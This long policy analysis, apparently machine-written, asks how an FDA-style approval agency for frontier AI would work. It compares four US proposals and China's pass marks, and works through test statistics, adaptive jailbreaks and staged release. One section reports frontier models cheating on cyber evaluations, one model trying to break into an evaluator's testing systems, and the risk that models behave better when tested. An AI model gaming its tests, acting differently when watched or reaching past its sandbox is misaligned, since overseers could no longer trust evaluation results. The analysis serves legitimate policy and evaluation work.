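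The FDA acquired its main powers after disasters. The poisonings that led to the 1938 law were terrible but limited. If the worst predictions about AI are right, the first disaster might be too large to learn from. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge this problem, which is a serious weakness in any plan to build up approval slowly. But passing a strict law now would not produce the missing measurements. An agency with a veto but no good tests would have to refuse nearly every model or approve models on weak evidence.

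### Approve the model or its uses?

Two research institutes studied the FDA to see what AI regulators could borrow, and they disagree about what an agency should approve.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts and looks mainly at the FDA's rules for Class III medical devices, the riskiest category, which includes some software. As a rule of thumb, the institute says a regulator should step in once it can identify a risk but before the risk has spread. That point comes just before sale for a drug but is less clear for an AI model. If criminals use a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, for example, the cause might lie in the model's training, in how the company released it, or in an application that somebody else built on it.

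The institute therefore recommends two approvals, one for a developer before it makes a foundation model widely available and another for a company that wants to use the model in a high-risk field. At first the regulator would mainly ask for disclosure and exploratory tests. It would set firm pass marks later, as it learned what to measure.

The AI Now Institute brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists and asked whether the United States needs an FDA for AI. Many answered, "No, at least not in that exact form". The institute thinks the FDA's methods suit finished applications much better than the models underneath. A regulator can test whether a program reads X-rays accurately, but nobody can list all the harms that a general-purpose model might cause. For those models, the institute suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole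 financial system, and requiring at least clear documentation.

The AI Now Institute also thinks that AI policy has focused too much on safety and has neglected whether products work. If a hiring program does no better than chance, there is no reason to accept even a small risk of discrimination. The FDA would ask for evidence of the benefit first.

Which institute is right depends on the harm. Approving applications makes sense for hiring or medical software, where a company has a particular product to sell and a regulator can test it in the setting where people will use it. It does little about the attacks that Northfield's staff discovered in Larch in July, because a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network will not seek approval. Only a decision about Larch itself, or about who may have access to it, could prevent that use.

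Both institutes worry that the FDA depends on the industry for money or expertise. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that the agency concentrates on direct danger to patients and can miss unfair effects across a population. Its example is software that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending on their care as a measure of how ill they were. A trial of a single product may not reveal a problem like this, and general-purpose models could cause many such problems at once.

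### A model that changes every week

Suppose Northfield won approval for Larch and released it in September. Northfield now updates the model every week, and customers use it for thousands of purposes. How would the FDA's rules apply?

A drug company needs the FDA's permission before it changes an approved drug's formula. If every update to Larch counted as such a change, Northfield would have to apply 52 times a year. At the FDA's standard pace of ten months per review, Northfield would have made about 43 newer versions before it got an answer on the first. Some of the delayed updates would be repairs to safeguards, so the rule would sometimes keep a more dangerous version in use. But if updates needed no permission, the approval would soon cover only a version that was no longer in use.

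The FDA has a quicker route for many medical devices, in which a company shows that its device is similar to one already on the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns of "predicate creep", where each device resembles the one before it but the latest is quite unlike the original. Weekly updates would make this much worse. Suppose Larch's safeguards block 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and the regulator accepts any update that lowers the figure by no more than half a percentage point. If each weekly update lowered it by half a point, every update would pass, but after a year the safeguards would block only 69%. The regulator could avoid this by comparing each version with the one it originally approved.

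A better precedent for Larch is the FDA's "predetermined change control plan" for medical software. A company describes in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can make those changes without a new approval. A new use still requires one. Northfield's plan might allow weekly corrections and stronger safeguards, as long as each version passed a fixed set of tests for dangerous abilities. Northfield would have to return to the regulator after a large new training run or a bad test result.

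This could work for the updates that Northfield makes itself. It would not cover customers who fine-tune Larch or connect it to new tools, unless Northfield controlled what they could do. Northfield could not control this if it had published the model's weights.

The thousands of purposes are harder to deal with. The Ada Lovelace Institute illustrates the FDA process with imaginary software that guides a robotic arm to take blood. Its makers test it on 50 patients at each of 15 sites, 750 in all, and aim to show 98% accuracy. The trial is manageable because the software has one job and everyone agrees on what counts as success. Testing Larch on the same scale for a thousand uses would take 750,000 people, and customers would find new uses before the trials ended.

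Doctors also use drugs for unapproved purposes, and the FDA mostly leaves that to their training and judgment. Larch's users have no comparable training, so a regulator could not rely on their judgment. It could instead check Larch only for a short list of severe dangers before approving it, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and leave medical or financial uses to the agencies that already oversee those fields. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes something similar for critical uses. An energy regulator, for example, would still have to approve Larch for use in a power system, but its review would be easier because another agency would already have examined the model.

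A limited approval like this seems the most workable version of the idea, but it gives up half of the FDA's standard. The FDA can accept a dangerous cancer drug because the trial measures benefits and harms in the same patients. With Larch, the benefits would be spread across millions of ordinary users, while the worst harm might come from a handful of criminals. No trial would measure both, so the regulator would have to decide how much danger to allow without a reliable estimate of the public benefit.

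## What would an AI approval agency do, step by step?

Even a limited approval system would need an agency with application forms, deadlines and a rule for refusing applications. Four proposals from 2023 and 2024, two research papers and two bills, describe how such an agency might work. They differ most over when a company has to stop and wait for the agency's decision.

### Licensing as a last resort

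In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues set out three ways to make AI companies follow safety standards. The mildest is self-regulation, in which companies certify their own compliance or let an outside body check it. A stricter option is a supervisory authority that can demand information, inspect sites, and publicly name and fine offenders, but only after they have broken a rule. The strictest is to require a licence in advance. The 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought licensing could be too burdensome for the models of 2023 but might become justified once models could threaten public safety on a large scale.

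In that case they would license the release of a model and possibly its development too. They cite the risk of theft and the lack of a clear line between development and release, since paid testers and the company's own staff often use a model before the public does. Licensing research is unusual but has precedents. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before it can fly, and most people who keep certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections. The rules on germs are the closer parallel because they are also partly meant to prevent theft.

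The paper also uses four imaginary systems to illustrate how test results should lead to a decision. A chatbot that can answer primary-school biology questions would face no extra restrictions. An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but doesn't generate new ideas could go on sale, but would need close monitoring because nobody can be sure what users will manage to do with it. An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them would need strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. A model that can design a new pathogen and order its manufacture should not be released at all, and its developer should consider deleting it.

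The monitored assistant could lose its restrictions after perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk. This is more lenient than the FDA's approach, because the restrictions could end even if no test had shown the assistant to be safe.

Anderljung and colleagues measure a model's danger against what people could do without it. By that standard, a model that repeats weapon-making instructions anyone can find in a library adds little risk. They also want developers to repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model.

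The paper does not choose an agency or set deadlines. Its first steps are agreed standards, reliable tests and a regulator with enough expert staff to challenge the companies. The state laws passed since then include some of the paper's lighter measures, such as incident reporting, but not the licence.

### Five phases, borrowed from aviation

*Certified Safe*, published in August 2024, sets out much of the missing procedure. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, whose five-phase process is modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A company needs the AI agency's approval to move from one phase to the next.

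In the first phase, "Ideation", the company discusses its plans with the agency and reports how much computation it expects to use. A model above 10^26 operations enters the process, and the agency can also bring in models that fall just below this threshold or have unusual designs. No model had crossed the threshold when the blueprint appeared.

Before training begins, a board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials takes charge of the case. To get a Training Authorization, the company has to predict how capable the model will be at several checkpoints, the moments during training when engineers save a copy of the model and test it. The company can base these predictions partly on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the computation and data used to train it.

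The forecasts determine how much security the company needs. If it overestimates a model's capability, it pays for protection it doesn't need, and if it underestimates it, it risks a forced pause. This is a good incentive to forecast accurately, but the agency may accept wide margins of error for particularly novel models, which are the most likely to turn out more dangerous than forecast.

During training, the agency compares the checkpoint results with the forecasts. If a result falls outside the agreed range, the company must revise its later forecasts and may also have to tighten security. If the model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving fast, the board can halt the run.

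During the same months, the agency writes most of the Certification Basis, which lists every requirement the model must meet before release. The company writes most of the certification plan, which lists the tests that will show whether the model meets those requirements.

The FAA sets precise requirements for aircraft. A twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet above the runway. Its emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard code.

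*Certified Safe* calls for AI requirements that are equally specific, that tests can show a model has met, and that together cover every serious danger. It does not list them, which is a large gap. Until the agency had built up a standard code, a company would have to start a training run, which cost around $100 million in 2024, before it knew what requirements the model would have to meet.

The phase after training is the one most like a drug review. The company runs the tests and explains how the results satisfy each requirement. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the company which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the company can offer more evidence, change the model or ask to release it in a more limited setting. Changing the model means repeating many of the tests, so a company in a hurry will probably prefer the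 limited release.

A successful applicant would receive a "model deployment card", which sets out where and how it may use the model. Any other use would be illegal. The card would also govern use inside the company, although the agency might drop some requirements for a model that only trusted employees can access.

After release, the company and the agency keep testing the model, the company reports incidents, and inspectors visit. The certificate does not need regular renewal, but the agency can recall a model. *Certified Safe* argues that any regulator with the power to recall a product also controls its release, and so is effectively an approval regulator. This argument holds only if the company has not published the model's weights.

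The blueprint lists three urgent tasks that must come before any of this: better tests, an agreed description of what makes a model ready for release, and ways to track and detect large training runs. Without a way to detect large runs, a company could avoid the whole process by lying about how much computation it used. The agency would also need protection for whistleblowers, good security for the secrets it holds, and a better way to choose which models to review than computation alone.

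*Certified Safe* remained a proposal, but Anthropic revived the aviation model in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic proposed an FAA-style testing regime in which the government could block or reverse a release.

### Four permits and three judges

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, had already written a complete draft law, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024). Posted in March 2024, it would have created a new agency called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued in its *Release* (2024) that private companies lack the right incentives to deal fully with the danger.

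The draft sorts AI systems into levels of concern, according to *RTFB*, a section-by-section review by the blogger thezvi. A system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations initially faces no restrictions. Above that threshold, which is a hundredth of the one in *Certified Safe*, the developer must register its training plan and test the system every month. If the system scores 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer must stop training, because the system now counts as "high-concern" and needs permits. Systems at or very near the frontier are also high-concern. The agency would have a year to define an even higher level of concern, and 30 months to write rules for releasing such systems.

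A high-concern system needs separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment. Each permit covers one model or one set of machines. If Northfield substantially changed Larch, or offered it to a substantially different group of users, it would have to apply again. thezvi supports the general idea but worries about how many applications a company would have to file during ordinary business.

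Existing systems are exempt, and specialised products such as self-driving cars, weather forecasting and fraud detection qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages. The fast-track list also includes image generators, and thezvi objects that the decision should depend on what a system can do rather than on what its maker says it is for.

Three randomly chosen officials called "AI judges" decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. They score the company's plans, such as those for preventing theft and forecasting what the model will be able to do. For a deployment permit, they also look for evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended. The draft doesn't set a passing score, so the agency would have to. The judges may also consider the applicant's reputation, which could keep out a reckless company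 but also a newcomer or a company that has annoyed the government.

A rejected company can go to an appeals board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. thezvi thinks this favors the wrong side, because it gives the company several attempts at approval even though approving a dangerous model by mistake is worse than delaying a safe one. Jules Robins, another reader, noted that the draft also gives a second official legal standing to challenge the agency's head for not being cautious enough. Still, an agency that can reject a company because of its reputation needs more outside checks than most agencies do.

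Training a model after the agency has refused a permit is a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, while using or improving a frontier model without ever applying is a misdemeanour punishable by six months to a year. A developer who expects a refusal therefore has a reason not to apply.

The draft would also let the President declare an AI emergency for up to a year, or longer if Congress consents. During that time the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or stop all frontier development. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". In law, prior restraint means banning speech before anyone has heard it.

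Developers who publish their weights would have had particular trouble meeting the deployment rubrics, which include plans for tracing every user, preventing later changes and shutting a model down. They cannot do any of these once the weights are public. Under the draft, the agency would still have had to weigh the benefits of openness and avoid automatic refusals. thezvi considers this incoherent, since almost any sensible set of requirements for a high-concern system would rule out publishing its weights.

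The draft never became a real bill. *Politico Pro* reported at the time that it had no congressional sponsors, according to the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). By July the Center for AI Policy had turned to cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection, on which it hoped to build consensus (*CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan*, 2024). It published a successor bill the following April (Center for AI Policy, 2025).

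### A Senate bill with the power to prohibit

Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine) proposed a narrower framework for frontier AI on 16 April 2024. They sent it to Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI. On 19 December, they introduced a bill with Maggie Hassan (D-New Hampshire).

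The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* deals only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, not with bias, misinformation or job losses. It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, are accessible to users in the United States, and are either general-purpose or designed for a dangerous field such as biology or hacking. The Commerce Secretary would recommend any changes to this definition at least every two years, but only Congress could make them.

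The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Its head would need national security experience and Senate confirmation. The office could hire up to 50 people outside civil service rules, which should help it compete for AI experts. Eight named agencies would each lend it at least one employee. The bill authorises $50 million for the office.

The office has a year to design a standard evaluation, which the developer then runs on its own model. The evaluation compares the model with a "baseline", meaning how well a person could create one of these threats without any covered frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a different comparison. Suppose ten models already on the market can help someone write the same computer virus. An eleventh adds almost no danger, but it would still score well above the baseline, because the baseline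 excludes help from the other ten.

After receiving the results, the office has 90 days to review the model if it chooses to. It can prohibit the release if it finds "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, but it must explain why. The company can then ask for a second review, which the office must complete within 90 days, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who also has 90 days.

The office can block a release, but companies do not need its approval. If it decides not to review a model, or fails to finish in time, the company may release the model. The bill does not clearly require a company to wait during a review, though it lets the Secretary issue regulations on timing. Leaving this detail for later would be dangerous, because a company could publish a model's weights the day after notifying the office.

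The bill would also require sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to check the identity of foreign customers, and owners of very large data centres to report those centres. Developers would have to follow federal standards for cybersecurity and for red teaming during training, but would not need permission to train.

The senators introduced the bill two weeks before that Congress ended, and Romney was about to retire. It got no further than referral to the Commerce Committee, and AGORA lists it as defunct.

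### The four designs compared

| | Anderljung and colleagues | *Certified Safe* | Center for AI Policy draft | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers coverage | Possible severe danger to the public; exact line left open | More than 10^26 operations, with some flexibility | 10^24 operations for monthly tests; dangerous or near-frontier capabilities for permits | More than 10^26 operations and a general or dangerous purpose |
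| Stage controlled | Release, possibly development | Training, internal use and release | Hardware, training, possession of weights and release | Release outside the company |
| Who tests | Developer and outside experts | Developer; the agency repeats a sample | Developer; private evaluators advise the judges | Developer; the office assesses the results |
| Standard for refusal | Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | Any requirement on the agreed list not met | Low score on rubrics the agency would write | "Insufficiently mitigated" national security risk |
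| Deadline | Left open | Schedule agreed for each model | 60 days | 90 days, if the office opens a review |
| Appeal | Left open | More evidence, a changed model or a narrower release | Appeals board, then the courts | Second review; Commerce Secretary |
| Penalties | Fines, loss of licence, exclusion from the market | Paused training, delayed certificate, recall | Up to 25 years in prison | Up to 10 years in prison; fines of up to $1 million a day |

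None of the four proposals sets a passing score on a test of dangerous capabilities that a model would need before it could go on sale. The Senate bill comes closest to providing a way to set one, because it limits the question to a few kinds of harm and requires a baseline and a standard rubric. *Certified Safe* has the most demanding standard in principle, but how strict it was in practice would depend on what the agency wrote into each model's list.

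The designs also handle mistakes in the threshold differently. Suppose a company uses better algorithms to build a model as capable as Larch with only 9 × 10^25 operations. The agency in *Certified Safe* could still call it in for review. Under the Center for AI Policy's draft, the monthly tests would identify it. The Senate bill would not cover it until Congress amended the law.

### One model, two agencies

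Suppose Northfield plans a new model called Alder, which will take 2 × 10^26 operations to train, twice the threshold in both *Certified Safe* and the Senate bill. Training will run from January to May, and the company hopes to release Alder in September. The test results below are invented.

Under *Certified Safe*, Northfield reports its plans in the autumn before training. It forecasts that Alder will complete 20% of a set of hacking exercises halfway through training (after 10^26 operations) and 30% by the end, give or take five percentage points. The board accepts the forecasts and the security plan, and training begins in January.

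In March, the halfway copy completes 40% of the exercises, far above the agreed range and already higher than the forecast for the finished model. Northfield has to explain what it now expects. The board pauses training for three weeks while the company moves the run to a more secure data centre. The agency also adds a special condition to the Certification Basis requiring Alder's safeguards to block at least 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

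Training ends in June, and the safeguards block only 97% of such requests. If criminals send 10,000 a day, 300 get through, but the agency was prepared to accept only 100. The agency repeats the test and gets the same result. Northfield asks to offer Alder only to 200 vetted security firms instead of retraining the safeguards and repeating many of the tests. The board agrees, and the card it issues in September makes any wider release illegal. Until September, Northfield's engineers may not use Alder for their ordinary work unless the agency separately certifies it for internal use.

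Under the Senate bill, Northfield doesn't file an application in the autumn. It follows the federal standards for cybersecurity and red teaming and reports its compliance. The result on the hacking exercises in March is just as surprising, but the bill gives the office no power to pause the training run. Training ends in May, and the engineers start using Alder in June. They don't need permission, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company.

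Northfield runs the standard evaluation in June and submits the results on 1 July. The office might decide not to review them. Alder can then go on sale to everyone in September with safeguards that block 97% of the requests, since the bill doesn't define that rate as a failure.

If the office opens a review, it has until 28 September to finish and another five days to tell Northfield the result. If it prohibits the release, the ban covers the 200 security firms as well as the public, because the bill doesn't allow the office to approve a model with conditions. Northfield could submit a plan for a limited release and ask for a second review, which might take until early January. If that failed, an appeal to the Commerce Secretary could last until April.

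If Northfield ignored the ban and sold Alder, the fine would be at most $1 million a day, or $90 million for three months. A company that earned $5 million a day from the model could decide to pay the fine and keep selling. Its executives would probably worry more about the ten years in prison for anyone who knowingly releases a prohibited model. But Northfield could obey the ban and still use Alder to help build its successor.

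## What evidence could show that a model is safe enough to approve?

An approval agency needs a pass mark, and none of the four American designs includes one. China has set numerical pass marks for generative AI services offered to the public, and more than a thousand services have completed its filing process.

### China's pass marks

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide for companies, traces the process to March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those used in news feeds and video apps. Companies had to file details of any such algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and carry out a security assessment. Interim measures issued in 2023 extended both duties to generative AI services with the same potential.

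A company first assesses its own service, then files through the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, which publishes the names of services that complete the process. A company that builds an app on a model someone has already filed only has to register the app locally. Once online, the app must display the model's name and number.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions by 31 October 2026. The number of filed services grew by two-thirds in ten months, from 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

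The pass marks are in a national standard that took effect in November 2025, which is available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and other Chinese AI companies helped to draft it. The company has to build three banks of test questions, update them at least once a month, and test its model on a random sample from each:

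| What the questions test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are clean |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The third question bank stops a company from passing with a chatbot that won't discuss anything sensitive. It must cover subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

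Of the 31 risks, eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Another 12 are commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, or violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. None of the 31 covers a model's ability to break into a network, help make a biological weapon or escape human control. An answer containing working malware might count as content prohibited by law, but the tests do not measure whether a model can carry out an attack. Larch could pass all three tests and still be able to do what alarmed Northfield's staff in July.

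The main pass mark is also lenient, since a service can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and pass. Because the questions are a random sample, a model that gives bad answers 11% of the time would still pass about one attempt in six, and the company can try again. The standard also recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, but does not clearly require the final test to use different ones. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements, given the fierce competition and rapid model updates in China.

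China's filing scheme falls between registration and approval. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* classes it as a business registration requirement. But a Chinese company must produce evidence about a particular service, not just the names and addresses that New York's disclosure rule requires, and the regulator can presumably leave the filing incomplete if it is not satisfied with the evidence. For a public chatbot, this probably works much like approval before release. The scheme does not cover models that companies use only internally, because the standard defines a generative AI service as one provided to the public. After a major update, the standard requires only a new in-house assessment.

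### How much a clean test proves

An agency worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would want far fewer than one bad answer in ten. If Northfield put 3,000 dangerous requests to Larch and Larch refused them all, Larch's true failure rate could still be above zero.

If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The conventional 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the largest p that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

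If a model completes 3,000 test trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. The largest typical phase 3 drug trials give about the same bound for a side effect that none of their patients had. If people use the model 100 million times a day, the test cannot rule out 100,000 failures a day.

| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures not excluded at 100 million uses |
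|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The number of uses that matters depends on the harm. Any of the 100 million uses might produce a wrong medical dose, but only some people ask for help with a cyberattack. If Larch received 10,000 such requests a day and failed on 0.1% of them, it would help with ten. An agency might accept ten convincing scam emails a day, but not ten usable recipes for a pathogen. So it would need a different pass mark for each kind of harm, and testing for the worst harms would require the most trials.

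Sending a model three million requests is fairly cheap, but a person or a program then has to judge three million answers. An automatic grader that missed half the failures would double the upper bound on the failure rate.

### Attackers who adapt and models that cheat

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Neither is true of people who are trying to defeat a safeguard.

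OpenAI tests its models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On its set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary requests for help with hacking would presumably succeed less often than these jailbreaks. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%.

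Real attackers can do better than that, because they learn from each refusal, change the next prompt and share what works. Suppose Larch refuses all 3,000 test requests, but a week after release somebody finds a way to disguise requests so that Larch almost always accepts them. If that person posts the method online, nearly all of the next 10,000 requests could succeed, even though the test was accurate for the prompts Northfield tried. OpenAI therefore uses automated searches to look for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many requests, before attackers find them. Such a search provides better evidence than a fixed list of questions, but a search that finds nothing shows only that one team did not find a jailbreak with the time and methods it had.

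A model can also undermine its own test. According to The Decoder, UK AISI found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most likely to search the internet for solutions, and its cheating also badly compromised a study by METR, an independent evaluator. During a task that a setup mistake had made impossible, another model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's own testing systems.

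These models acted to raise their scores, which can make a model look more capable than it is. For an approval agency, a model that behaves well only during testing is more worrying. If Larch could distinguish tests from real use and behaved more carefully in tests, all 3,000 trials would make it look safer than it is. Another 3,000 trials would halve the calculated bound without adding any information about how Larch behaves with real customers.

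### How quickly a result goes stale

Even a sound test measures only one model at one time. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into without human help. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. The designers of earlier ranges planted a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy had no such route.

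OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished; an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. About four months after Sol's release, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute's chief executive had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

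Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) details most of the following caveats. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would perform differently. No security team was watching the network or responding, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, although the models still had no passwords or other login details.

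UK AISI considers the result a floor on what the models can do, and notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts. If an agency had approved Sol in July because the model could not break into a network like this, its decision would have depended partly on how hard its testers had tried.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a large improvement over Sol in an outside evaluator's tests on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. A graded test like this would be more useful to an agency than Zero Energy alone, because it can still distinguish between models once the best ones pass the easier levels.

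UK AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut this to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would more than quadruple during a ten-month review, the FDA's standard pace. The model under review would not change, but the agency would be judging it with tests designed for much weaker models.

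### Testing for danger

An agency could test whether a model has a particular dangerous ability and require stronger protection if it does, instead of asking the company to prove that the model is safe. OpenAI uses its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity this way. A model can reach the threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. UK AISI believes its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

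Finding danger takes far fewer trials than ruling it out. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 12 runs out of 12, its true success rate in that setting is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. If it fails all 12, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, and better prompts might raise it further. A dozen runs can give an agency a solid reason to refuse a model or attach conditions, but only weak grounds for approving one.

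Failing an easy test is better evidence of safety than failing a hard one, because a model that cannot complete a simple attack, even with expert help and its safeguards removed, probably cannot complete a harder one alone. This argument worked reasonably well for older models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier UK AISI range, a 32-step attack that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a newer version later succeeded in six of ten. Leading developers can no longer rely on their models failing at that level.

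The agency would also have to decide who sets the test and who marks it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises a June 2026 executive order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set a classified cyber standard and decide which models meet it. Liu proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres that do not depend on developers' money.

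Whether a model should go on sale depends on its safeguards as well as its dangerous abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite the Critical rating, with tighter safeguards for the public. An approval agency would have had to decide whether those safeguards were good enough, including against attackers who adapt to them.

### A written safety argument

The safety case that Marcus wanted in 2023 could combine these kinds of evidence. British regulators already require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. In a safety case, the company makes a claim, such as "releasing this model will not make serious cyberattacks much more common", and breaks it down into smaller claims that a reviewer can check.

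Suppose, as before, that 300 requests for help with cyberattacks get past Alder's safeguards each day. Northfield might add that its monitoring catches 90% of those before the user gets anything useful, leaving 30. It might then argue that most of the people who made those 30 requests lack the skill to carry out the attack.

Laying out the argument this way shows the reviewer where it could fail. The figure of 30 is right only if the monitoring works as well on requests that got past the safeguards as on others. A disguise that gets a request past the safeguards may well get it past the monitoring too, and if it always did so, all 300 requests would succeed. The reviewer could then ask Northfield to test the two together against the same attackers, which would be much more useful than asking for another thousand questions.

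Northfield writes its own safety case and has an incentive to choose favourable assumptions, so the agency needs staff who know enough to spot them. A safety case also can't make up for missing measurements. If nobody knows how often criminals with a working attack program manage to shut down a hospital, even a carefully structured estimate is a guess. A good safety case could support approving a particular release with stated conditions, but not a general claim that Alder is safe. A new kind of jailbreak should be enough to reopen the safety case.

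### Approval in stages

An agency could also approve a model for a small group first and let more people use it as evidence accumulates. Developers already do something like this. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI gives approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests, and that the company continues to monitor those users.

Staged release can produce far more data than laboratory testing. Suppose 200 vetted security firms each use Alder 250 times a day for 60 days. If none of those three million uses causes a serious failure, the upper bound on the rate of serious failures falls to one in a million. At 100 million uses a day, a failure rate at that bound would still mean 100 serious failures a day.

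The security firms' three million uses would provide strong evidence about whether Alder accidentally damages customers' systems, but much weaker evidence about how it responds to someone determined to misuse it, because these firms are not criminals. The agency would also see only the failures that somebody notices and reports. If monitoring catches half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to two in a million. This approach does not work once the model's weights are public.

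For common, limited harms, such as bad medical advice, staged approval is probably the best evidence available. Problems appear while few people are using the model, and the agency can repeat its tests with newer methods before each expansion, which would reduce the damage from an outdated test. Staging offers much less protection against a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because a single failure among the first users could be catastrophic. The agency would have to decide who may use such a model without evidence from real use, relying mostly on capability tests and whatever Northfield could show about its safeguards.

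## What does a test achieve if it cannot block a release?

CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain already run some of the tests an approval agency would need, but neither can block a release. Their findings have an effect only if someone else acts on them. Companies have sometimes fixed a serious flaw within a day, but in other cases the testers got a model late or not at all.

### What the testers get to see

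CAISI has announced agreements with five American companies. It reached the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Meta was not named in either announcement.

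By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the testers a version with weaker safeguards or none. If the public version of Larch fails to produce a working attack, a tester can use a version without safeguards to find out whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it.

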